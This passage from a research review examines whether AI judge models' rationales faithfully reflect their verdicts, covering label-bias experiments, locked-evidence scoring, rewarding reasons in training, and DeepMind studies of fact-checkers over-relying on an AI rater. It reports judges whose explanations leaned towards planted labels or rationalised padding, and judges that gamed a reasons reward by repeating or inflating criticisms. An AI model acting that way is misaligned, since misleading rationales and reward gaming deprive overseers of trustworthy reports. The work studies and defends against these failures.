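| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
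| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. But a judge that preferred whatever came from a language model should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were flipped, and these judges mostly stayed with summary 1. If one measures the shift as Marioriyad and colleagues did, by subtracting the flipped result from the true one, it is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. The presence of labels may have mattered more than what they said. (A separate breakdown in the paper has the flipped labels moving verdicts towards summary 2, which doesn't fit these counts.)

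In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time after seeing the true labels. These figures probably also overstate the labels' effect, because a model may treat any new information after its answer as a sign that the answer was wrong.

Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations judges gave with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the two lists in each pair on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

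That figure is so large that it is hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a distance of 0.75 means the two explanations have a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is close to opposite meanings. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more similar. The reported numbers would make more sense as the paper's second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Either way, rewording isn't necessarily a fault, since a judge can express the same reason in different words.

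A second, more informative measurement was whether the explanation had moved closer to a description of the label the judge had seen. This happened in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in no more than 10% for the other three judges. So an overseer of Mistral or Llama might have read a rationale that leaned towards the label, and was therefore a poorer guide to the summaries, even though the label hadn't changed the verdict.

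### Writing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues propose a fix called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't change these notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes, and the total scores determine the verdict.

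They compared this with the simple set-up and with structured reasoning, where the judge has to consider the same four criteria but nothing is locked. The shift here is the rise in the share of verdicts for summary 1 between the blind and true conditions:

| Set-up | Ties without labels | Shift towards the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 0% | 0.29–0.51 |
| Structured reasoning | 71–84% | 0.55–0.71 |
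| Locked evidence | 82–94% | 0.00–0.01 |

(The 0.51 is for Gemma, whose verdict counts imply 0.46.)

Judges in the simple set-up could shift less than judges using structured reasoning, which weakens the paper's conclusion that structured reasoning makes judges more susceptible to labels. In the simple set-up, judges never declared a tie, so they already picked summary 1 about half the time, and their shift couldn't go much above 0.5. Three of them reached that limit by picking summary 1 every time. With structured reasoning, most verdicts started as ties, so a much larger shift was possible. Four of the five judges still ended up picking summary 1 less often with structured reasoning than without it.

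The printed prompt for structured reasoning asks for the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, much of their reasoning may have come after the decision, and the comparison provides little evidence about reasoning that comes before it.

Locked evidence did much better, but mostly by producing ties. A tie is the right answer for nearly equal summaries, as the human check confirmed. However, a useless judge that called everything a tie would also show no shift. The few verdicts that weren't ties are reassuring, since they stayed close to evenly split when labels appeared. The experiment can't show whether a judge with locked evidence still picks the better summary when one is better, or whether it resists a label that favours the worse one.

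Locking the evidence also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding changed 4% to 11% of verdicts in the simple set-up, 9% to 14% with structured reasoning and at most 2% with locked evidence. With structured reasoning, 48% to 70% of the explanations fitted the padding, for instance by treating extra length as extra detail, compared with 15% to 26% with locked evidence. Calling padding "detail" is worse than failing to mention a label, because it gives the overseer a false reason to accept the verdict.

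Locking the notes makes the score depend on them, which improves faithfulness. But the judge still chooses what goes into the notes, and in the printed prompt it can see the labels while it writes them. It could quote a summary's two weakest sentences and ignore a dozen good ones, and the score would then follow exactly from a biased selection. An overseer can easily check that the quotations are real, but would have to read the whole summary to find out what the judge left out.

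A related method did much less for a newer judge. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to work out the requirements of each task, cite something it had observed for every one, and pass the work only if it could do so for all of them. They also tried a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. Because their note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, it was false when the judge had been right and true when the judge had been wrong:

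| Added instruction | Right verdicts reversed by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Don't defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |

Without added instructions, the judge followed true notes more often than false ones. When it had to cite evidence, it followed both almost equally often. The requirement therefore made the judge's trust in the notes less calibrated, because it removed many of the good corrections but few of the bad reversals.

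The likely reason is that this judge already had enough evidence. In one file-sorting task, it confirmed both with and without the note that the agent had moved all 21 files, but with the note it marked the sorting as inadequate because some placements were "debatable". A judge that reasons like this can cite a real file for every requirement and still reach the verdict that the note suggested. Locked scoring might do better because its final step is arithmetic, but the judge could still give a low score for a debatable placement.

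The one-line instruction worked best against false notes, perhaps partly because the people who wrote it knew what kind of note to expect. It also prevented more than half of the useful corrections, so it suits cases where earlier opinions are unreliable better than cases where they are usually right. If a developer can remove irrelevant information, such as a filename, that is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

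### What judges do without a rationale

Rationales that leave out so much may have no effect on the verdict, and judges might do as well without them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 judge models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They compared verdicts given after an explanation, as their prompt normally requires, with verdicts given alone.

The researchers measured consistency by showing each judge every pair of answers in both orders and checking whether its two verdicts matched. They made easy pairs from the answers of six models of very different ability, and hard pairs from several answers by the same model.

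| Judge | Inconsistent with explanation, easy | Without, easy | With explanation, hard | Without, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent when they didn't write an explanation first. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Many of the changes were tiny, but those for Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B were large, so writing the explanation first affects consistency for at least these two judges. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent without an explanation on both kinds of pair, so whether explaining first helps depends on the judge.

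The test may underestimate the value of reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, because they are reasoning models and may still reason when the written explanation is removed. Across the 13 judges, the more inconsistent ones also made more errors on questions with known answers, but a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by declaring every pair a tie.

An explanation can affect a judge's verdict and still omit a label that influenced it. The label, such as a date or an expert's opinion, may influence which faults the judge looks for. The judge then writes the faults it finds into its explanation, which leads to the verdict. Every sentence in the explanation could be true and could have affected the verdict, even if none mentions the label. Deleting the explanation would show that it affects the verdict, but only swapping the label would reveal the label's influence.

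Feng and colleagues also had judges write their criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%, which they take as evidence that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. An overseer can compare each rationale with the fixed criteria. If the criteria for a question about eggs put accuracy first and the rationale discusses only tone, the judge hasn't applied its own standard. But fixed criteria don't prevent a label from affecting how the judge scores accuracy, so a developer would still have to run the swap.

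## Right verdict, wrong reasons: checking and training rationales

Planting a label tests only for the influence that somebody thought to plant. A broader check is to compare a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for the same verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February, made this comparison for 19 language models. Some of the models picked the experts' preferred answer about equally often but gave very different reasons.

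### Matching reasons one to one

Wang, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences in prose. The comparisons were split equally among general conversation, code, technical subjects and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 broke the experts' explanations into separate points. It dropped vague remarks, duplicates and contradictions, and kept only points about faults. Each comparison ended up with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

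Each judge listed its reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict. Another model then scored how fully the list covered each human point, from 0 to 1. A vague reason such as "B has a better plot" earns nothing. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad statement can't earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that the judge matched:

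RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

Here N is the number of comparisons, nₖ is the number of human points for comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching.

In the paper's main example, a user wanted ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B, and so did both o3 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models:

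| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Matched | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A is over 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |
| **Share matched** | **3 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters. It gave no sign of having checked the length, so it might have praised the heading even if the ads had been too long.

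Across all 1,000 comparisons, the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The scores were nearly the same when DeepSeek-R1 was the matching model instead of the Qwen model that Wang, Liu and colleagues normally used. The ranking of the judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

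### What a low score leaves open

A score of 0.4 means that the judge's list covered 40% of the human experts' points, not that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. A judge can miss those points while giving other reasons that are true. In another of the paper's examples, a judge correctly noted that an answer had misspelled Valencia as "Valcia", but the judge scored zero because the experts had listed three other faults.

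The human experts' points can also be debatable. The user who asked for ads didn't say whether the limit of 100 was in words or characters, and the experts assumed characters. If the user meant words, response A was well within the limit, and o3 earned credit for a mistaken complaint.

A perfect score isn't a realistic target either. A judge that may list only five reasons can match at most five of seven points. A more useful target would be the score a second group of experts would get against the first group's points. People notice different faults, so that score could be well below 1.

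The most important limit of rationale consistency is that it measures whether a judge's stated reasons match human reasons, not whether they are the actual reasons for its verdict. A judge that chose B for its emoji would score 100% if it listed the experts' four points and zero if it gave the emoji as its reason. o3-mini's rationale may well accurately describe a superficial judgment.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, but the study contains no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything.

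### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Developers usually train judge models by giving a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied this by a reward for the reasons:

reward = AP × verdict reward

AP, or average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Each matching reason contributes the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge matches three. If the matches are its first, third and fourth reasons, AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.60. If they are its third, fourth and fifth, AP is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. Because AP is multiplied by the score for the verdict, the judge scores zero if its verdict is wrong or none of its reasons match.

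These are the results, with benchmark accuracy for the larger of the two judges they trained:

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

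Rewarding only verdicts made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that contained praise for one answer but no comparison with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell below 0.1%. But on creative writing, the combined reward did little more than prevent the decline.

### Other ways to reward reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) also found that training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. Among Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the share whose reasons missed the decisive points of a reference explanation rose from 40.0% before training to 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. The paper's own method, which gives a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons pass, lowered the share to 29.2%.

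Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' rationales against them. For HelpSteer3 it merged the human reviews, but for two other datasets it was given the right verdict and had to supply the reasons. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the lowest failure rate of any model, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. It may be an excellent judge, but its failure rate could be low partly because the same model wrote the references and did the checking.

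*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder reward. A right verdict earns 1 even if its reasons are poor, plus a bonus if the judge's main criticisms are similar enough to those in a human critique. Because human critiques are expensive, another model learns to predict the bonus for comparisons without one.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score rationales without using reference explanations. They treat each rationale as a "decision certificate" and check whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows from it. If several rationales reach the same right verdict, the training favours the one with the best score. This should be fairer to a judge that spots a real fault the experts missed, such as the misspelled name. But language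 models do the checking, so their mistakes affect the training.

### Better judgment or better-sounding reasons

The hopeful interpretation is that rewarding reasons improves the judgment itself. These judges write their reasons before the verdict, so if training teaches a judge to count characters or look for a missing product name, it has better information when it decides. The gain on JudgeBench is the best evidence for this, because a judge that had only learned to imitate experts' comments would be unlikely to get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the judge as a reward model to train another model, which scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% when they used the judge trained on verdicts alone.

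The worry is that the judge learns what good reasons sound like while something else still determines its verdict. The training prompt instructs it to predict which answer "human expert annotators" will favour, and its reward for reasons depends on what those annotators wrote. It could learn to predict typical expert complaints without basing its verdict on them. Its errors would then be harder to see, because a wrong verdict would come with the kind of specific reasons that reviewers associate with careful work.

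When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge model only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them. It had learned to write reasons that matched the experts' without using them to decide. Rewarding the verdict as well discourages open contradictions, but a judge can also avoid them by settling on a verdict early and choosing reasons to fit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues saw judges exploit the reward for reasons directly. At first the reward depended on the share of human criticisms that a judge covered, and the judge learned to write far too many. After they changed the formula, it learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told the model that computes the similarity to check for repetition. Average precision has a similar weakness, because an extra reason at the end of the list can raise the reward but never lower it. (Length alone can't explain the rise to 37%, since the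 evaluation gave every judge the same number of reasons.)

The results for the smaller R-Align judge, with 8 billion parameters, are mixed. On HelpSteer3, 44.6% of its right verdicts had failing reasons after training on verdicts alone, compared with 34.6% after R-Align. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 72.9% and 73.1%, as one would expect if it had learned to give better explanations for the same verdicts. But when Lai and colleagues used the two versions to train another model, the R-Align version led to a higher average score across eight benchmarks, 59.7 compared with 57.6. Unless that difference is noise, the judge's verdicts had probably improved in a way that its accuracy on HelpSteer3 didn't capture.

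The accuracy gains make it likely that rewarding a model's reasons improves at least some verdicts. But the gains don't show that any particular rationale gives the real reason for its verdict, which matters because an overseer reads rationales one at a time.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fault, then checked whether the judge's new rationale reflected the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, their training raised the share of rationales that did so from 64.5% to 88.9% and reduced the share that repeated a claim the edit had made false from 34.0% to 11.1%. But a judge could update its rationale while its verdict still depended on formatting, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rationales reflect how the judge decides.

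A better experiment would edit the answers and watch the *verdict*. It needs two judges that differ only in whether their training rewarded reasons. For each verdict, the researchers would make two separate edits to the losing answer:

- **Repair the faults that the rationale mentions.** In the ads example, this means naming the product and shortening the text.
- **Change something that the rationale doesn't mention.** They might add emoji or a heading.

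If rewarding a judge for its reasons improves its judgment, its verdicts should respond more to the repairs and less to the emoji than the other judge's do. If the rewarded judge has only learned to give reasons that sound right, both judges' verdicts should respond in much the same way, even though their rationales look different. He and colleagues tested explanations of reward models with a similar kind of edit, and most of the explanations failed.

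To find out whether the judge's errors had become harder to see, researchers would still have to show people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts from both judges and compare how many right and wrong verdicts they accept from each.

A faithful rationale could fail the test if researchers repair only some of the faults it mentions. If someone adds the product name to response A but leaves it too long, the judge may still prefer B because of the length, even if the missing name was a real reason for the first verdict. Researchers would therefore have to repair all the mentioned faults together, or use answers with only one serious fault.

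### Can another model check a rationale?

Developers can't run careful experiments on every rationale, so they may ask a second model whether the reasons are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) shows that a "yes" from the second model can mean little. In the study, twenty language models explained denials made under fixed rules, such as those for US public housing, food assistance and access to computer systems. Because the rules are exact, Arunkumar V could calculate whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision.

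In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the application would still be denied because of the home. Among 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% likewise named no set of facts that, if changed, could get the request approved.

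Three judge models then rated 2,800 explanations each, all for requests that the rules had denied for more than one reason. Two of the questions were whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved:

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons | How well that rating identified explanations that could work | How well the rating for "would this work?" identified them |
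|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The last two columns give the probability that the judge rates an explanation that could work above one that couldn't, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

A reason can be true without being enough to act on, so the judges' ratings for correctness didn't have to predict what would work. But the judges approved nearly every explanation, and their ratings were also a poor guide to whether an explanation named a rule that had really caused the denial, with scores of only 0.54 to 0.56.

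The direct question about the outcome worked much better for two of the judges, but not for Qwen3.8-27B. Arunkumar V could tell which judges were reliable only because exact rules gave the right answers. No such rules exist for preferences between two chatbot answers, so a developer would first have to test the checking model on rationales that people have already assessed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or flawed. Three models assessing the critiques unaided were right 73%, 49% and 27% of the time. When the same models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. But a developer who uses a judge model to avoid paying people to read the answers won't have a human critique for the model to use.

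*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether 120 rationales supported their verdicts, it agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of them. In every mistake, it rejected a good rationale. However, each flawed answer in the benchmark had one planted error, which gives a checker something definite to look for. The annotator could also see the model's decisions, which may have raised the agreement.

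A developer can often test a judge model's rationale directly instead of relying on a second model's opinion. If the stated reason for a low score is a missing product name, the developer can add the name and run the judge again. This takes little effort, whereas a family applying for housing has to sell its assets before it learns that the explanation it was given was incomplete.

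## Fact-checkers shown an AI rater's evidence, reasoning and verdict

Even an accurate rationale can lead its reader to the wrong decision, so researchers have to test what people do with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes showing human raters AI-written critiques as a natural way to improve their ratings. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about DeepMind's work on such help, Bridgers (2024) explained that it may raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate than they would be alone when the AI is wrong.

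*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports DeepMind experiments in which people checked facts with help from a judge model, with different groups seeing different parts of its output. This is the closest test so far of how human overseers use what a scoring model produces besides its score.

### The sentences and the AI rater

The test used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the chatbot was called Bard. A typical example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

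Jain and colleagues built the judge model, which they call an AI rater, by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, and quotes evidence word for word. It then explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence. They discarded reports that failed a format check, which left an average of about 33 per sentence, and took the majority verdict. The AI rater's *confidence* is the share of the remaining reports that agree with the majority, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

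The reasoning that people see therefore explains only part of how the AI rater reached its verdict. The rater decides by a vote among many reports but shows the reasoning from just one report on the winning side. With 33 reports and a confidence of 0.6, about 20 reports support the verdict and 13 oppose it, and only the confidence figure reflects those 13. A reward model trained on human preferences between reports picks which of the 20 to display, which probably favours reasoning that people find convincing.

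### Why people get the doubtful cases

The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, were right 75.1% of the time without help. Taking the majority of several people's ratings raised this to 80.6%, so replacing the AI rater with people would have made the fact-checking less accurate overall.

But people did better than the AI rater on sentences where its reports disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638, the AI rater was right about 92% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let it decide those and sent the 280 to people. This produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

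They chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the measured improvement is probably slightly too large. A range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the AI rater alone.

Sending the doubtful cases to human overseers changes what they need from the explanations that come with a score, because a display that encourages people to agree with the AI rater is much riskier on those cases.

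### Ten groups and what they saw

To find out which parts of the output help, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with different participants in each:

| Group | Search results | Selected quotations | Reasoning | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | | | | | |
| Search | ✓ | | | | |
| Evidence | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Reasoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Reasoning and confidence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
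| Verdict | | | | ✓ | |
| Verdict and confidence | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning and verdict | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Full display | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Debate | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

The debate group saw two reports for each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone could also search the web. The instructions warned the assisted groups that the AI rater makes mistakes, and another warning appeared above its output.

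In the paper's sample report, about vitamin C in strawberries, the reasoning leaves out a conflicting figure that appears in the selected quotations. According to the reasoning, 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 milligrams, adults need 40 milligrams a day, and strawberries are therefore a good source. But one of the quotations gives a usual range of 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply an eighth of the daily amount. People who see only the reasoning can't tell that the sources disagree.

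### Which displays raised accuracy

On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided people were right 67.3% of the time and the evidence group 73.3%. No other group did significantly better than the unaided one. The unaided figure is lower than the earlier 71.3% because it averages individual ratings instead of taking a majority vote. (One chart's caption gives it as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the study's other figures.)

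The search group scored 68.7%, barely above the unaided group, although it spent the longest on each sentence. The useful part was apparently the AI rater's choice of quotations, which saved people from reading through pages of results but left the conclusion to them.

The debate group did worst, at 64.9%, though the difference from the unaided group could be chance. The two groups also didn't differ significantly on the sentences the AI rater got right or on those it got wrong, so people may have ignored the reports. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that two reports are a lot to read. The result is therefore weak evidence against two-sided explanations in general.

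The advantage of evidence is less certain than it first appears, because the researchers compared nine assisted groups with the unaided one. The p-value was 0.023, so a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if evidence had no effect. But with nine comparisons, it isn't very unusual for one to reach that level by chance. The evidence group did significantly better than the debate group and the verdict-and-confidence group, but not significantly better than the groups that saw reasoning.

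### Right and wrong verdicts

The differences are much clearer when one separates the sentences the AI rater got right from those it got wrong:

| Group | Accuracy when the AI rater is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures. If people are right on 86% of the 60.5% of sentences where the AI rater is right, those sentences contribute 52 points to their overall accuracy of 69.8%. The other 17.8 points must come from the 39.5% of sentences where the AI rater is wrong, and 17.8 divided by 39.5 is 45%. The study's regression analysis implies a similar figure, about 43%.

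When the AI rater was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right less than half the time on questions with two possible answers. They did significantly worse than people who had no help.

Showing fact-checkers the AI rater's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their agreement with right verdicts by about 15 points and with wrong verdicts by about 16, so they became no better at telling them apart. The 16 is approximate because Jain and colleagues also counted "can't confidently assess" as an incorrect rating. Showing the evidence without the verdict raised agreement with right verdicts by 8 points and, if anything, slightly lowered agreement with wrong ones.

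Of 100 doubtful sentences, the AI rater gets about 40 wrong. Unaided people would catch 24 of these errors, people shown the evidence 25, and people shown the reasoning and verdict only 18. On the 60 or so sentences the AI rater gets right, the three groups would get 17, 13 and 8 wrong, respectively.

Showing the AI rater's confidence alongside its reasoning and verdict did little to protect people from its mistakes. The display labelled the confidence as "low" and gave a percentage, which the instructions explained. When the AI rater was wrong, people who saw this display still did significantly worse than those with no AI help. When it was right, they scored 84%, compared with 86% without the confidence figure.

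Jain and colleagues also found significant over-reliance when people saw the verdict with its confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone. This doesn't show that the confidence figure made people more trusting. The estimated harm with the figure was only just large enough to be significant, and people shown the displays without significant harm were also less accurate on the AI rater's errors than the unaided group, except with search and evidence. The study gives good evidence that reasoning and a verdict together mislead people, but it doesn't settle what a verdict does alone.

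### When a display is worth showing

A simple formula connects these results:

net effect = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

Here a is the AI's accuracy on the cases people see, the gain is how much the display raises people's accuracy when the AI is right, and the loss is how much it lowers their accuracy when the AI is wrong.

For the reasoning and verdict, the gain was 86 − 71.3, or 14.7 points. Multiplying by 0.605 gives 8.9 points of extra accuracy overall. The display stops paying when the losses cancel this out:

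0.395 × loss = 8.9, so loss = 22.5 points

Overall accuracy would therefore drop only if people's accuracy on the AI rater's errors fell from 61.5% to below 39%. It fell to about 45%, which leaves a net gain in overall accuracy of about 2.4 points. With the regression's estimate of 43%, the net gain is between 1 and 2 points. So this display probably didn't lower overall accuracy, even though it made people much worse at catching the AI rater's errors.

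Whether the display helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 100 doubtful cases, people who see it make about 9 fewer mistakes on sentences the AI rater got right, but miss 6 to 7 more of its errors. If missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as overturning a right verdict, people would do better with no help. That is likely to be true for an overseer whose main job is to find errors.

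The formula also suggests how the best display changes with the AI's accuracy, provided the gains and losses stay the same:

- **Below 53%,** the reasoning and verdict make people less accurate than they would be alone.
- **Below 74%,** evidence helps more than the reasoning and verdict do.
- **Above 76%,** the AI alone is more accurate than a person who sees its reasoning and verdict.

That leaves only a narrow range, between 74% and 76%, where a person shown the reasoning and verdict would be the best choice. These numbers are rough, because people's gains and losses would change on easier sentences. But the range is narrow for a general reason, which is that a display that mainly makes people agree with the AI works best when the AI is usually right, and a person is needed less then.

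Jain and colleagues saw something similar for sentences on which the AI rater was more confident. Some other displays did better than evidence on those sentences, but using them didn't improve the combined system, probably because the AI rater alone did better still.

### A wrong verdict can come with good evidence

The study counts the AI rater as wrong whenever its final verdict is wrong, even if its quotations are accurate and relevant. This affects how to interpret the finding that evidence did no harm. For example, the AI rater might find a quotation that contradicts a sentence, misread the quotation, and call the sentence accurate. A person who sees only the quotation has what they need to get the answer right, while a person who also sees the reasoning may repeat the misreading.

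So evidence may have done no harm because it was often good, rather than because people noticed when it was bad. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities with their measure. They would need to grade the quotations as well as the verdicts, then look at the cases where the quotations supported the wrong verdict. Evidence might mislead people in those cases as badly as reasoning did.

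Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a result that looks more favourable to explanations. In the study, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and could click to read two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Across all groups, people chose to use the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

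This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because everyone in the experiment saw the verdict. Warren and colleagues could test whether an explanation adds to the effect of a verdict, but not whether people would have done better with neither. Their study was also too small to rule out modest harm. People who saw an explanation used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for people who didn't see one.

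Explanations did make people less likely to open every source document. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% with one. A reader who trusts the explanation may therefore miss a passage that contradicts it. Designers who want people to use the evidence could show it before the explanation, or leave the explanation out.

### Bonuses and practice

Participants recruited online for an hour or two may put in less effort than a professional overseer. To test whether this explained the over-reliance, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus. Anyone who made at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right was paid double for the hour.

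The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI rater got wrong. But it didn't reduce over-reliance. People who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the over-reliance.

The benefit of evidence was harder to reproduce. With the bonus, people who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

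Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who were shown evidence, and took a majority vote on each doubtful sentence. Combining these votes with the AI rater's confident verdicts was 91.3% accurate overall, significantly better than both the AI rater alone (87.7%) and the earlier combination with unaided people (89.3%).

The evidence may not explain all of the two extra points, because the people had changed too. The new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of them probably had practice. If they rated the same 280 sentences, they must have got about 85% of them right to bring the total to 91.3%. That is 14 points above the unaided majority in the first round, whereas evidence had raised individual accuracy by only 6 points.

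A later wave allowed a fairer comparison, because people with and without help worked during the same period. Unaided people's individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Using majority votes and the same cut-off, the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918.

The full display now made people significantly less accurate on the doubtful sentences. They were right on 70.0% of them, compared with 74.1% for unaided people. In the earlier experiment, people with the full display had been slightly more accurate than unaided people. Accuracy with the display changed little between the two experiments, while unaided people improved by almost 7 points.

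The formula helps to explain this. Suppose a display pulls people towards the AI's verdict so strongly that their own skill hardly matters. As they get better at the task, the display helps them less when the AI is right and hurts them more when it is wrong. The same display and AI can therefore help beginners but hold back experienced people.

Practice may not have caused the improvement, since the people who came back may have been better at the task from the start. Participants could also join more than one group in the later wave, which made the comparison less reliable than in the original experiment. Either way, a developer can't tell from a test on new recruits whether a display will help an experienced team, and a test on the team itself may be out of date a few months later.

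### The same accounting on other tasks

Evidence is unusually useful in fact-checking because a short quotation can often settle whether a claim is true. Members of the same research group have since tested other tasks and other kinds of help, with newer models.

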